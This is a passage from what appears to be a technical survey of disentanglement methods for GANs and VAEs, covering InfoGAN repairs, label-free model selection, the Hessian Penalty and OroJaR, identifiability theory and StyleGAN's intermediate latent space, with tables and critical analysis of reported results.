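From the top of the table to the bottom, disentanglement scores rise and image quality falls. Strengthening the reward within VPGAN has a similar effect. In the first version, raising the reward's weight from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the disentanglement score from 58.4 to 64.5 but worsened the FID from 22.3 to 32.8.

The comparison also favours VPGAN because training rewarded it for nearly the same thing that the score measures. A fairer test is to add the loss to CascadeVAE, a VAE-based method, on datasets whose true factors are known. On dSprites, the variation-predictability score rose from 59.2 to 65.5, but the FactorVAE score only went from 91.3 to 91.7, a change far smaller than the spread between runs. On Shapes3D, the FactorVAE score rose from 94.7 to 95.6. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the loss adds little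 on these datasets because independence matters most there. The CelebA traversals are better evidence for the method. In InfoGAN, the code that turned the head also changed the smile, while VPGAN's did so much less. About a third of VPGAN's coordinates had no visible effect, which is preferable to every coordinate having a small mixture of effects.

A year later, in *Where and What?*, Zhu and colleagues changed how the reading error is counted. They again generate pairs that differ in one coordinate, and a network estimates the codes of both images. Each estimate has to be right for the changed coordinate, but only the average of the two has to be right for a shared coordinate, so opposite errors there cancel out. Mistakes about the changed coordinate are therefore penalized more, which encourages the generator to give each coordinate a simple effect that is easy to read. With this loss alone,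 the FactorVAE score on dSprites averaged 0.84.

The repairs are hard to rank because their papers start from very different versions of InfoGAN:

| Method | FactorVAE score on dSprites | InfoGAN in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| *Where and What?* | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.82 |

InfoGAN's reported score varies by 0.21 across papers, while the scores of the three methods meant to fix it are within 0.08 of each other. Lin and colleagues' version of InfoGAN scores higher than IB-GAN without a new reward, though this does not show how IB-GAN would score with the same training changes.

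### Choosing a model by agreement

Since results depend heavily on the random seed, a user has to choose among trained models, usually without knowing the true factors. Lin and colleagues propose ModelCentrality, which rests on the idea that well-separated models should resemble each other, while badly mixed ones are each mixed in their own way. It uses the other models in place of the true factors:

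1. Train N models, each with a generator G and a network Q that reads codes back from images.
2. For each pair of models i and j, generate images with G_j and read them with Q_i. Compute the FactorVAE score as if model j's codes were the true factors, and call it A_ij.
3. Average the two directions to get B_ij = (A_ij + A_ji)/2.
4. Give each model the average of its B values with all the others, and choose the model with the highest average.

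ModelCentrality was tested on 76 InfoGAN-CR models trained on dSprites with nine combinations of settings. The model it chose had a FactorVAE score of 0.92, a DCI of 0.77 and a MIG of 0.45. An earlier method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), also selects models by agreement but compares their codes by regression or rank correlation. Its two versions chose models with FactorVAE scores of 0.86 and 0.84 from the same pool. On 3DTeapots, a set of rendered teapots that vary in colour and rotation, ModelCentrality's choice among 90 models scored 1.00, compared with an average of 0.82 for InfoGAN-CR with settings chosen using labels.

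The comparison with UDR is fair, but the comparison with labelled tuning is less fair because it sets averages over runs with one good setting (0.88 on dSprites and 0.82 on 3DTeapots) against single models picked from large pools (0.92 and 1.00). Someone with labels could also have picked the best single run. The 1.00 also does not mean perfect separation, since the same model had a DCI of 0.75 and a MIG of 0.53.

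Agreement is a good guide only if the mixed models disagree with one another. Suppose 10 models in a pool of 100 are well separated and agree with each other at 0.95, while every other pair agrees at 0.5. A separated model then averages 0.54 and a mixed one 0.50, so the method picks a separated model even though 90 of the 100 are mixed. But if 30 of the mixed models share the same mixture and also agree at 0.95, they average 0.63, and the method picks one of them.

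Correlated training data could easily cause this. A pool of models like Träuble and colleagues', which typically learned one coordinate combining object size and camera angle, would share that mixture. The score would also miss a factor that most of the models leave out, because it treats another model's codes as the complete list of factors.

*Where and What?* offers a method that does not need a pool. On Shapes3D, Zhu and colleagues took a model with separate coordinates for wall colour and floor colour, rotated the two coordinates, and added up the perceptual distance between neighbouring images along an axis. The total was lowest when the axis changed a single colour. They therefore prefer models with a small total, which they call traversal perceptual length (TPL). Across 1,800 of the VAEs that Locatello and colleagues trained on dSprites, the TPL and DCI rankings had a correlation of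 only 0.44. Models that ignored some of the factors had short traversals, so TPL ranked them too highly. Leaving out models with four or fewer active coordinates raised the correlation to 0.72, but choosing that cut-off requires a rough idea of how many factors there are.

Later work still treats selecting models without labels as unsolved. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) and *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) both use UDR, which picks the settings that give the most consistent results across random seeds. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls label-free selection a significant open problem and tunes its models with the true factors instead. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023)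 reports that label-free scores can identify disentangled models, but only when training included some weak supervision.

### Rotations and polar coordinates

Lin and colleagues also looked for data on which their own method fails. The usual 3DTeapots images leave out some orientations, including any that show the bottom of a teapot. In three dimensions, the result of several rotations depends on their order. Turning a book a quarter-turn about the vertical axis and then a quarter-turn about the left–right axis leaves it in a different orientation than making the same turns in reverse order. One code per axis therefore cannot describe every orientation while keeping the codes' effects separate. Other descriptions avoid this problem, such as two numbers for the direction in which the teapot's lid points and one for its spin about that direction, but they require a reference axis, and the choice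 of axis is arbitrary.

The InfoGAN-CR paper reports that several runs trained on teapots in every orientation unexpectedly learned roughly the same description, with the vertical as the reference axis. It suggests that the lighting was responsible, because the program that draws the teapots places the light overhead. When the light direction was chosen at random for each image, neither InfoGAN-CR nor FactorVAE learned a separated description. The earlier runs had agreed because of the lighting, so a method that selects models by agreement would have favored them. That choice would suit anyone who wanted the vertical axis, but the axis came from how the images were drawn, not from the teapots' geometry.

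For the second test, they drew a white disc at one of 27 distances from the centre of the image and one of 40 angles, giving 1,080 images. They gave FactorVAE, InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR two codes each, hoping that one would control distance and the other angle. In all three models, the codes mixed distance and angle.

One likely reason is that the angle is hard to read back. A code that runs from −1 to 1 has two ends, but angles form a circle, so the two ends produce almost the same image and Q cannot distinguish them. When the disc is at the centre, the angle has no effect at all. Horizontal and vertical position would be easier to read back, but unlike angle and distance from the centre, they are not independent here, since a disc at the far right cannot also be at the top. Circular factors do not always cause failure, because the teapots also turn through a full circle and the best model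 there scored 1.00.

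## Penalising the generator's derivatives

InfoGAN and its successors reward codes that a second network can read back from the image, but a mixed code can still earn the full reward. Two later methods instead estimate how the image responds to small changes in the code and add a penalty based on that response to the generator's loss. The Hessian Penalty (2020) discourages one coordinate from altering the effect of another. Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization, or OroJaR (2021), discourages two coordinates from changing the image in similar ways.

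### The Hessian Penalty

Peebles and colleagues start with a single output of the generator, such as the brightness of one pixel. Its Hessian entry for coordinates i and j is

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

The inner derivative is the effect of z_i on the pixel. If its derivative with respect to z_j is zero, a small change in z_j leaves that effect as it was. The penalty adds up the squares of all the off-diagonal entries:

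$$\mathcal{L}_H(G) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}^2$$

For a whole image, the method computes this sum for every output and takes the largest.

If the off-diagonal Hessian entries are zero for every code, each pixel must be a sum of separate functions, g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + …. Few pictures can be described this way. Changing a ball's colour changes the pixels it covers, which depend on its position, so the entry for colour and position is not zero even when each has its own coordinate. Requiring the penalty to be exactly zero would therefore rule out some well-separated codes. Peebles and colleagues call their penalty a weak prior. They give it a small weight and, when training a GAN, apply it to the generator's internal layers rather than to the pixels.

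A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 outputs, each with its own Hessian, which is too much to compute at every training step. Peebles and colleagues estimate the sum with random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Multiplying out gives

$$v^T H v = \sum_i H_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} H_{ij}\, v_i v_j$$

The first sum is the same for every v, because each vᵢ² is 1. Any variation between random vectors must come from the off-diagonal entries. The products vᵢvⱼ for different pairs of coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and every pair appears twice in the second sum. A pair therefore adds (2Hᵢⱼ)² to the variance, while it adds Hᵢⱼ² twice to the penalty, so the variance is exactly twice the penalty:

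$$\mathrm{Var}_v(v^T H v) = 2\,\mathcal{L}_H(G)$$

For example, let H have 0.5 and 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.3 in both off-diagonal positions. Then vᵀHv is 1.2 when the two entries of v have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ. The variance is 0.36, which is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, 2 × (0.3² + 0.3²).

The method doesn't need H itself, since a finite difference gives vᵀHv directly:

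$$v^T H v \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\big[G(z + \epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z - \epsilon v)\big]$$

The formula compares the output at z with the outputs one step ahead and one step back along v. If the output changes at a steady rate along that line, the three terms cancel. Peebles and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and two random vectors, so each code needs five runs of the generator. Because the steps are not tiny, the formula also works for piecewise-linear networks, whose exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

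The discriminator trains as usual, and the generator's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}_H(G)\big]$$

where L_adv is the ordinary GAN loss and λ is 0.1 or 0.025, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning a finished GAN often worked as well as training from scratch, or better, provided that λ rose gradually over 100,000 steps or more. Without this warm-up the generator sometimes collapsed.

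A layer can lower the penalty by shrinking its activations, which later layers then amplify again. Peebles and colleagues saw this happen, with no gain in disentanglement. They largely avoided it by applying the penalty just after the normalisation layers, which bring activations to a fixed scale.

### OroJaR

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, object that the Hessian Penalty treats each output separately. Factors such as shape, size and rotation change many pixels together, and a constraint on one pixel at a time is, they argue, too weak to separate them. They instead compare the whole pictures of change that two coordinates produce, which are two columns of the Jacobian. The comparison multiplies the columns pixel by pixel and adds up the products. A total of zero means that the columns are orthogonal,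 or perpendicular, either because the two coordinates change different pixels or because the overlaps cancel out. For one layer of the generator, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_{i \neq j} (a_i \cdot a_j)^2$$

where a_i is column i of the Jacobian of that layer's output and the dot stands for the comparison just described. The full loss adds up the layers under the penalty. A related penalty in StyleGAN2, path length regularisation, also pushes the columns towards being perpendicular, but favours equal lengths as well.

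Wei and colleagues estimate the loss with the same random vectors, putting JᵀJ in place of H. The quantity whose variance they need is (Jv)ᵀ(Jv), the squared length of the change that a step along v makes, and

$$Jv \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\big[G(z + \epsilon v) - G(z)\big]$$

Pythagoras's theorem explains why this works. If the coordinates' effects are perpendicular, the squared length of their combined effect is the sum of their squared lengths, whichever direction each coordinate moves in. If two effects overlap, the combined change is longer when they reinforce each other and shorter when they cancel, and the estimate measures this difference.

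### Three linear generators

Take an image of two pixels, in which the first shows hair length and the second shows pose. The separated generator is x = (z₁, z₂). Three other generators mix the coordinates:

| Generator | Effect of z₁ | Effect of z₂ | Off-diagonal Hessian | Product of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear: x = (z₁ + z₂, z₂) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Rotation: x = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
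| Stretched rotation: x = (2(z₁ + z₂), z₁ − z₂) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 |

The Hessian Penalty is zero for all three, as for every linear generator, because each coordinate has the same effect everywhere. It penalises interactions between coordinates, but a coordinate can change two factors at once without interacting with any other coordinate.

OroJaR penalises the shear because z₂ also changes the pixel that z₁ changes. It does not penalise the rotation, although each coordinate changes hair length and pose by equal amounts. When hair length changes the image twice as much as pose does, OroJaR penalises the rotation too, because the inner product of the two coordinates' effects is 4 − 1 = 3. That product would be zero only for rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees, which keep one factor per coordinate.

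OroJaR therefore depends on the factors having clearly different strengths. If hair length changed the image by only 10% more than pose did, the loss for a 45-degree rotation would be about 200 times smaller than if hair length changed the image twice as much as pose did. Equal strengths are not unusual. For example, moving a round object sideways changes an image as much as moving it up by the same distance.

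OroJaR also assumes that the true factors have perpendicular effects. Suppose that turning the head shifts the hair, so that the first pixel shows hair length plus pose. The generator that separates the two factors is then the shear, and OroJaR penalises it. An orthogonal generator can produce the same distribution of images, but one of its coordinates raises hair length by 0.53 and pose by 0.85, and the other raises hair length by 0.85 and lowers pose by 0.53. These coordinates move the image along the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the images vary most and least. For a linear generator with a Gaussian code, OroJaR amounts to principal component analysis, whose components need not be factors that anyone would name.

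Wei and colleagues also argue that OroJaR indirectly makes the Hessian diagonal, which would make it a stronger version of the Hessian Penalty. Polar coordinates are a counterexample. Suppose a generator takes a distance r and an angle θ as its code and outputs a dot's coordinates, (r cos θ, r sin θ). Changing r moves the dot outwards and changing θ moves it around the circle, so the two effects are always perpendicular and OroJaR is zero. But changing θ moves the dot more when it is further out, so the off-diagonal Hessian entries for the two coordinates, −sin θ and cos θ, are never both zero. The shear satisfies the Hessian Penalty but not OroJaR, so neither condition implies the other.

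### Results on shoes and rendered objects

Peebles and colleagues tested their penalty on ProGAN, an earlier GAN by Karras and others that starts with small images and adds resolution in stages. The codes had 12 coordinates in every experiment but one, which used three. The Edges+Shoes dataset mixes 50,000 photographs of shoes with 50,000 outline drawings of them. Each CLEVR dataset has about 10,000 computer-drawn scenes. CLEVR-Simple scenes have one object that varies in colour, shape, and horizontal and vertical position. CLEVR-Complex scenes have two such objects, each also varying in size, for ten factors in all.

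Fine-tuning with the penalty on Edges+Shoes cut the perceptual path length (PPL) from 1809.7 to 554.1, while the FID rose from 14.0 to 17.3. The penalty reduced image quality more than this comparison shows, because an ordinary ProGAN trained for as many steps as the fine-tuned model reached an FID of 10.8, though its PPL worsened to 3154.1. After fine-tuning, one coordinate produced drawings below zero and photographs of shoes above zero. Raising it further changed the shoe's style and colour but kept its outline. Neither the ordinary ProGAN nor one trained with InfoGAN's reward had such a coordinate.

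On CLEVR-Simple, training from scratch with the penalty worsened the FID from 3.5 to 25.0, whereas fine-tuning with it worsened the FID only to 6.1. Fine-tuning also gave a lower PPL (39.7, compared with 45.7 from scratch and 61.5 without the penalty).

The penalty also switched off surplus coordinates. On CLEVR-Simple, six of the 12 coordinates had almost no effect on the image. On a version where a red cube moves along a single line, only one coordinate stayed active. An ordinary ProGAN spread its effects fairly evenly over all 12, whatever the number of factors. A coordinate that does nothing has no interactions to penalise, so the generator can ignore it as long as the other coordinates supply enough variety. This is useful when the number of factors is unknown, as it usually is with photographs.

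On CLEVR-Complex, one coordinate changed the colours of both objects, although the two colours are independent in the data. The linear examples show how the penalty can allow this. If the left object's colour is z₁ + z₂ and the right object's is z₁ − z₂, every pixel still responds to each coordinate at a steady rate, so the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero. The penalty did what Peebles and colleagues designed it to do, even though the colours stayed mixed. When they measured the pixel Hessians directly, the largest entry lay on the diagonal in 85% of them after fine-tuning on this dataset, up from 64%.

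Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with OroJaR and added the variation predictability score, which measures how often a network correctly identifies which coordinate changed between two images. The ordinary GAN in this comparison is the one trained for longer.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary GAN | Hessian Penalty | OroJaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges+Shoes | PPL | 3154.1 | 554.1 | 236.7 |
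| | FID | 10.8 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| | Variation predictability (%) | 15.5 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| CLEVR-Simple | PPL | 64.5 | 39.7 | 6.7 |
| | FID | 3.8 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| | Variation predictability (%) | 27.2 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| CLEVR-Complex | PPL | 84.4 | 74.7 | 10.4 |
| | FID | 5.5 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| | Variation predictability (%) | 25.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 |

OroJaR has the best PPL and variation predictability on all three datasets. It beats the Hessian Penalty by only four to six points in variation predictability, much less than the Hessian Penalty's lead over the ordinary GAN. Its large lead is in PPL, which measures smoothness rather than separation. Image quality still suffers, most of all on CLEVR-Complex, where the FID nearly doubles.

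On CLEVR-Simple, OroJaR left five of the 12 coordinates active and had a predictability score of 76.9%. If the other seven had no effect, a network could only guess among them, which would limit its overall accuracy to 50%. Either the inactive coordinates still have faint effects, or the score covers only the active ones.

The traversals are consistent with the scores. On CLEVR-Complex, the Hessian Penalty's coordinate for one object's shape also changed the other object's shape or colour, while OroJaR had separate coordinates for the left object's colour and for each object's shape. On CLEVR-Simple, the Hessian Penalty used two coordinates for horizontal position, and OroJaR used two for colour, each covering different colours.

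Wei and colleagues also trained a small GAN with six coordinates on dSprites, a dataset of white shapes with five known factors. Its variation predictability was 54.7% with OroJaR on the first four layers and 30.9% without it. Adding a fifth layer to the penalty lowered the score to 52.3%. SeFa, which analyses only the first layer of a finished generator and is in effect the one-layer case of OroJaR, scored 48.6%, so it achieved about three quarters of the gain without retraining. In the traversals, five of OroJaR's coordinates controlled horizontal position, vertical position, rotation, size and shape, and the sixth did nothing, whereas the Hessian Penalty mixed rotation with position and size with shape. Because the true factors are known, a MIG or DCI score would have tested disentanglement more directly than variation predictability, which can be high even when a coordinate changes several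 factors together, as long as it does so consistently.

### When perpendicular effects identify the factors

Even if the true factors have perpendicular effects, other codes may have them too, as the rotation shows. Several theorems give the extra conditions needed for the true factors to be the only such code.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* derives the orthogonality condition from an idea in the study of causes: the separate mechanisms that produce an observation should not be fine-tuned to each other. In its example, several people talk at once in a room with microphones. Each speaker's position determines how that voice reaches the microphones, and nobody chooses a position to suit the others. Two directions chosen independently in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the paper takes perpendicular effects as the mathematical form of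 the idea. It measures violations with

$$c(f, s) = \sum_i \log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}\right\| - \log |J_f(s)|$$

where s is the vector of factors, f is the function that turns them into observations, and |J_f| is the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant. The first term is the logarithm of the volume of a box whose sides have the lengths of the effects. The second is the logarithm of the volume of the slanted box that the effects really span. The two are equal only if the effects are perpendicular. The measure is 0.35 for the shear, 0 for the rotation and 0.22 for the stretched rotation. Rescaling a coordinate does not change it, whereas halving all of a generator's derivatives cuts OroJaR's loss by a factor of 16.

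The paper proves that this measure excludes two well-known families of false solutions. One is Darmois's construction, which turned height and weight into height and weight-for-height. If the observed variables depend on each other, the score of such a code is always positive, which is worse than that of a true code whose effects are perpendicular. The other is the function in the impossibility theorem that converts a code to a Gaussian, rotates it and converts it back. The proof for this family assumes that the true generator preserves angles and that at least one of the factors mixed by the rotation is non-Gaussian. The proofs do not rule out every other mixed code.

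Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, give a complete guarantee under a stricter condition called local isometry: JᵀJ = I, so the effects are perpendicular and also equally strong. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Find each image's nearest neighbours, work out the main directions of variation within each neighbourhood, and fit these local maps together into a single code. With unlimited data, this code equals the true one up to a linear transformation.
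2. Apply linear independent component analysis (ICA) to undo the linear transformation.

The second stage is necessary because no rotation changes JᵀJ when the factors have equal strength. Orthogonality then can't determine the axes, so they have to be found from the shape of the factors' distribution. As in any linear ICA, this stage fails if the factors are Gaussian. The guarantee also applies when the isometry holds only after each factor is rescaled separately.

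To test this on realistic images, Horan and colleagues used trained StyleGAN2 generators to make sets of 3,000 images, varying only two directions in the intermediate space for each set. The algorithm recovered both factors in all eight sets. In a set of cats that varied in fur colour and pose, the mean correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The test favoured the algorithm, though, because Horan and colleagues drew the factors from uniform distributions and chose directions that a principal component analysis had already found.

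One defence of local isometry is a theorem that an isometric code can approximate any smooth surface of images as closely as one likes. But this means we learn little about a dataset from knowing that it has an isometric code. The case for local isometry depends on the assumption that the isometric code matches the factors people want.

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, study how far the strict condition can be relaxed. They prove that the factors are identifiable if the generator is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles, and there are at least three independent factors, of which at most one is Gaussian. In a conformal generator, all the factors have equally strong effects at any given point, but that strength may vary from point to point. They prove much less for generators whose effects are only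 perpendicular, as OroJaR requires. If such a generator is already known near the edge of the latent domain, no smooth, gradual change to its interior can preserve both the distribution of images and the perpendicular effects. An unrestricted generator allows infinitely many changes that preserve this distribution, for example by twisting the codes inside a small disc. The theorem does not rule out a separate false solution that no gradual change would reach, but Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable.

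Buchholz and colleagues also list exceptions, which explain why the Gaussian is the hard case. If the images themselves have a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction, every rotation of them gives another code with independent coordinates and perpendicular effects. Requiring non-Gaussian factors, such as uniform ones, does not help, because a generator can stretch each factor separately into a bell curve while keeping the effects perpendicular. The problem extends beyond rotations. Suppose a dot's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. Its distance from the centre and its angle are then also independent and have perpendicular effects, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. They consider such cases too special to be a general obstacle.

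A standard GAN's Gaussian code does not by itself make it one of the exceptions, because the generator can reshape each coordinate. Suppose the generator first converts each coordinate to its rank, so that hair length and pose are uniform between 0 and 1, and each factor changes its own pixel. If the code is first mixed by the 45-degree rotation from the impossibility theorem, then at the point where both coordinates are at their 90th percentile before the rotation, their effects on the image have a cosine similarity of −0.93. These effects are nearly opposite, so OroJaR penalises them heavily. OroJaR misses the rotation only where the two reshaping curves are equally steep. That is roughly true near the centre of the Gaussian, where most codes lie, and exactly true everywhere if the generator is linear with factors of equal strength.

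### Correlated factors and the impossibility theorem

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* drops the requirement that factors be independent. Its main result rests on these assumptions:

- The generator is smooth in a strong sense (analytic, which means that its behaviour around any one point determines it everywhere) and invertible on the set of images it produces.
- Different factors have perpendicular effects at every point.
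- Two generators that produce the same images may differ, at each point, by a rotation of their directions of effect. If that rotation stays constant whenever one factor varies alone, it must also stay constant when several vary together.
- The factors have bounded ranges, and every combination of values can occur, although some combinations may be rare.

Under these conditions, the factors are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling each one. The proof compares two generators that satisfy the conditions and produce the same images. Since every combination of factor values occurs, stretching each factor separately turns the latent domain into a cube. The function that converts one generator's code into the other's must then map the cube onto itself and faces onto faces. On a face, the direction out of the cube in one code must match the direction out in the other. Along an edge, this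 fixes every direction, so the rotation between the codes can only reorder or flip coordinates there. At a corner, the rotation is constant along every edge that meets it. The assumption about joint variation then makes it constant in all directions, and analyticity extends this to the whole cube.

A Gaussian distribution has no faces or corners to fix the axes, so the paper has a separate version for independent factors. This version allows unbounded ranges but at most one Gaussian factor. It also requires the image to approach a limit as a factor goes to its extreme, which excludes linear generators with Gaussian codes.

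The paper challenges the impossibility theorem by adding the assumption that the generator's effects are perpendicular. The two results are compatible because Locatello and colleagues allowed any generator. In a later commentary, they write that their theorem "does not account for the structure that real world generative models may exhibit", and perpendicular effects are a structure of this kind. In the rotated ranks example, the mixed generator still exists and still fits the data, but its effects are no longer perpendicular, so it falls outside the class that the new theorem considers.

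How much this helps depends on whether the assumption holds for the factors people care about. The paper uses the assumption to define what a concept is, not as a property to check in a dataset. The theorem recovers concepts in that sense, but hair length and pose may not be among them if turning the head moves the hair. The condition on joint variation is even harder to judge because it concerns derivatives of every order. The paper states it for pairs of generators but intends it to apply to each one. The way a generator's directions of effect change as each factor varies alone must determine how they change when several vary together. The proof needs this condition to extend from the corners to the interior, so perpendicular effects alone do not give the result.

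The experiments support the theorem in settings built to satisfy its assumptions. The paper reports results for 720 normalising flows (exactly invertible generative models) trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. All fitted the data about equally well, but flows trained without a constraint failed to recover the factors. Those trained with an orthogonality penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent.

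A second experiment removes orthogonality from a standard VAE, which adds independent noise to each latent coordinate. Earlier work has shown that this noise encourages the coordinates to have perpendicular effects. Replacing it with a more flexible kind lowered the average DCI score from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, over ten seeds. The loss of orthogonality probably caused the drop, but the flexible noise may also have changed training in other ways. Neither experiment used a GAN, and the paper calls enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions an important open problem.

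Orthogonality is one of several conditions on the generator that could identify factors without any assumption about how often their values occur together. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) sets out a family of them. The strictest requires each factor to change its own set of pixels. A looser one allows the sets to overlap as long as neither contains the other, with some further technical conditions. Glasses and age fail both, since ageing changes the whole face, including the pixels that glasses change. Another condition, like the Hessian Penalty, concerns cross-derivatives. Every linear generator, including all three in the table, has cross-derivatives of zero, so a theorem based on them has to exclude linear generators by some other assumption.

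None of these results lets a standard GAN separate correlated features. The theorems for dependent factors allow the latent code to be dependent too, but a standard GAN's coordinates are independent by construction. In the earlier example, where femininity and hair length have a correlation of 0.84, a linear generator can have one coordinate that changes only hair length, while the other changes both features. But the two coordinates' effects are not perpendicular, so OroJaR penalises this generator. If the two features change separate pixels equally strongly, the only orthogonal solution has one coordinate that raises both features by 0.96 and another that raises femininity by 0.28 and lowers hair length by 0.28. The penalty therefore spreads the mixing from one coordinate to both. Träuble and colleagues saw the same pattern in their VAEs.

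## Adding a learned intermediate space

InfoGAN, the Hessian Penalty and OroJaR each add a term to the training loss and keep the generator's usual input, a vector of independent random numbers. StyleGAN, the generator that Karras and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the loss but inserts a second network between the random code and the layers that draw the image. Those layers then work from a code whose distribution the second network learns. The proof that correlated features force a mixed code does not apply to this intermediate space, W, but nothing in the loss makes training separate the features there.

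### From a random code to styles

A traditional generator receives z in its first layer. StyleGAN's first layer instead receives a block of learned numbers that is the same for every image, and the code enters from the side:

1. A mapping network, f, passes z through eight fully connected layers. Both z and its output, w, have 512 numbers.
2. For each of the 18 layers of the image-drawing network, g, a learned affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) turns w into a style. The style holds a scale and a bias for every feature map, which is a grid of activations within the layer.
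3. The layer normalises each feature map and then applies the style to it.

The third step is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN):

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is the i-th feature map, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and y_{s,i} and y_{b,i} are its scale and bias. The normalisation removes the scale set by the previous style, so each style affects one convolution before the next style replaces it. There are two layers at each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 pixels, so early styles affect the coarse layout and late ones affect fine detail.

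A style applies the same scale at every position in the image, so it suits properties of the whole picture, such as pose or lighting. For details such as the exact position of each hair, every layer also receives its own image of random noise. When Karras and colleagues changed only this noise, individual hairs moved but the person's identity and pose stayed the same.

### What a learned density allows

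The coordinates of w don't have to be independent, so correlated features don't have to share a coordinate as they do in z. In the earlier example, where 10% of men and 70% of women have long hair, the mapping network could let w₁ control only sex and w₂ only hair length. It would then send 45% of codes to the region for short-haired men and 5% to the region for long-haired men. The mixing still takes place inside f, but a person who edits w instead of z avoids it. If the photographs contain no long-haired men, f can leave that region of W empty instead of bending the space around it.

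Karras and colleagues expect training to disentangle w because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled code. This is a hypothesis about what networks learn easily, and the loss still depends only on the images. For any invertible matrix M, a generator can replace w with Mw and have every affine transformation undo M first. The styles, images and loss then stay the same, even if each coordinate of the new code mixes every factor.

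The architecture gives some reason to expect factors to follow straight directions in W. Each style is an affine transformation of w, so if f tangled the factors in a strongly curved way, the image layers would have to untangle them. But multiplying by the matrix M keeps straight directions straight, so this is no reason to expect a factor to line up with one of W's 512 axes.

### The ablations on faces

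Karras and colleagues tested variants of the generator on the face photographs of FFHQ. They measured perceptual path length (PPL), which is low when images change smoothly, and linear separability, which is 1 when flat boundaries divide the codes perfectly by attribute. Lower is better in every column:

| Generator | Space | FID | PPL | PPL at path ends | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
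| Traditional | Z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| The same generator | W | 4.87 | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 5.06 | 283.5 | 285.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based, two mapping layers | W | 4.43 | 217.8 | 199.9 | 6.25 |
| Style-based, eight mapping layers | W | 4.40 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The second and third rows describe the same generator, measured in Z and in W. Adding a mapping network improved its images but made Z far more entangled by both measures. Once the image layers take w as input, nothing constrains Z directly, so image quality can improve while Z becomes more entangled. Karras and colleagues take this to illustrate that Z can be arbitrarily entangled, as the impossibility theorem would also lead one to expect.

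The separability score is exponential, so its rise from 10.78 to 170.29 means that the remaining uncertainty per attribute roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.128 nats. That uncertainty was 0.047 in W and 0.033 in the full style-based generator. The path lengths are easier to compare, because a path in Z and the corresponding path in W join the same two images. Stretching or shrinking either space therefore does not change the result.

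The mapping network accounts for only part of the gain. A style-based generator with the mapping network but without noise inputs had a PPL of 446.2 in W, worse than the traditional generator's 412.0 in Z, although its separability was already 3.61. Adding the noise inputs cut the PPL to 200.5 and barely changed the separability (3.54). The PPL may have fallen because a generator without noise inputs has to derive the position of every hair from w, so a tiny step in W rearranges the hair. Deepening the mapping network from two layers to eight improved separability from 6.25 to 3.79 but slightly raised the PPL. The tables don't show how much the values vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

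*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes earlier measurements of the intrinsic dimension of StyleGAN's latent codes, which is the number of directions they occupy. The dimension falls through the mapping network and is lowest in W. This is consistent with W being a simpler space, but rotating W would not change its intrinsic dimension, so the result does not show that any coordinate controls a single factor.

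### Style mixing and other costs

Because each layer has its own style, a user can take some styles from one face and the rest from another, which Karras and colleagues call style mixing. Copying the styles for resolutions of 4 to 8 pixels transfers pose, general hairstyle, face shape and glasses. The styles for 16 to 32 pixels transfer smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open or closed, and those for 64 pixels and above transfer mainly the colours. Separating features by scale is useful but coarser than separating individual factors, since pose and glasses are copied together.

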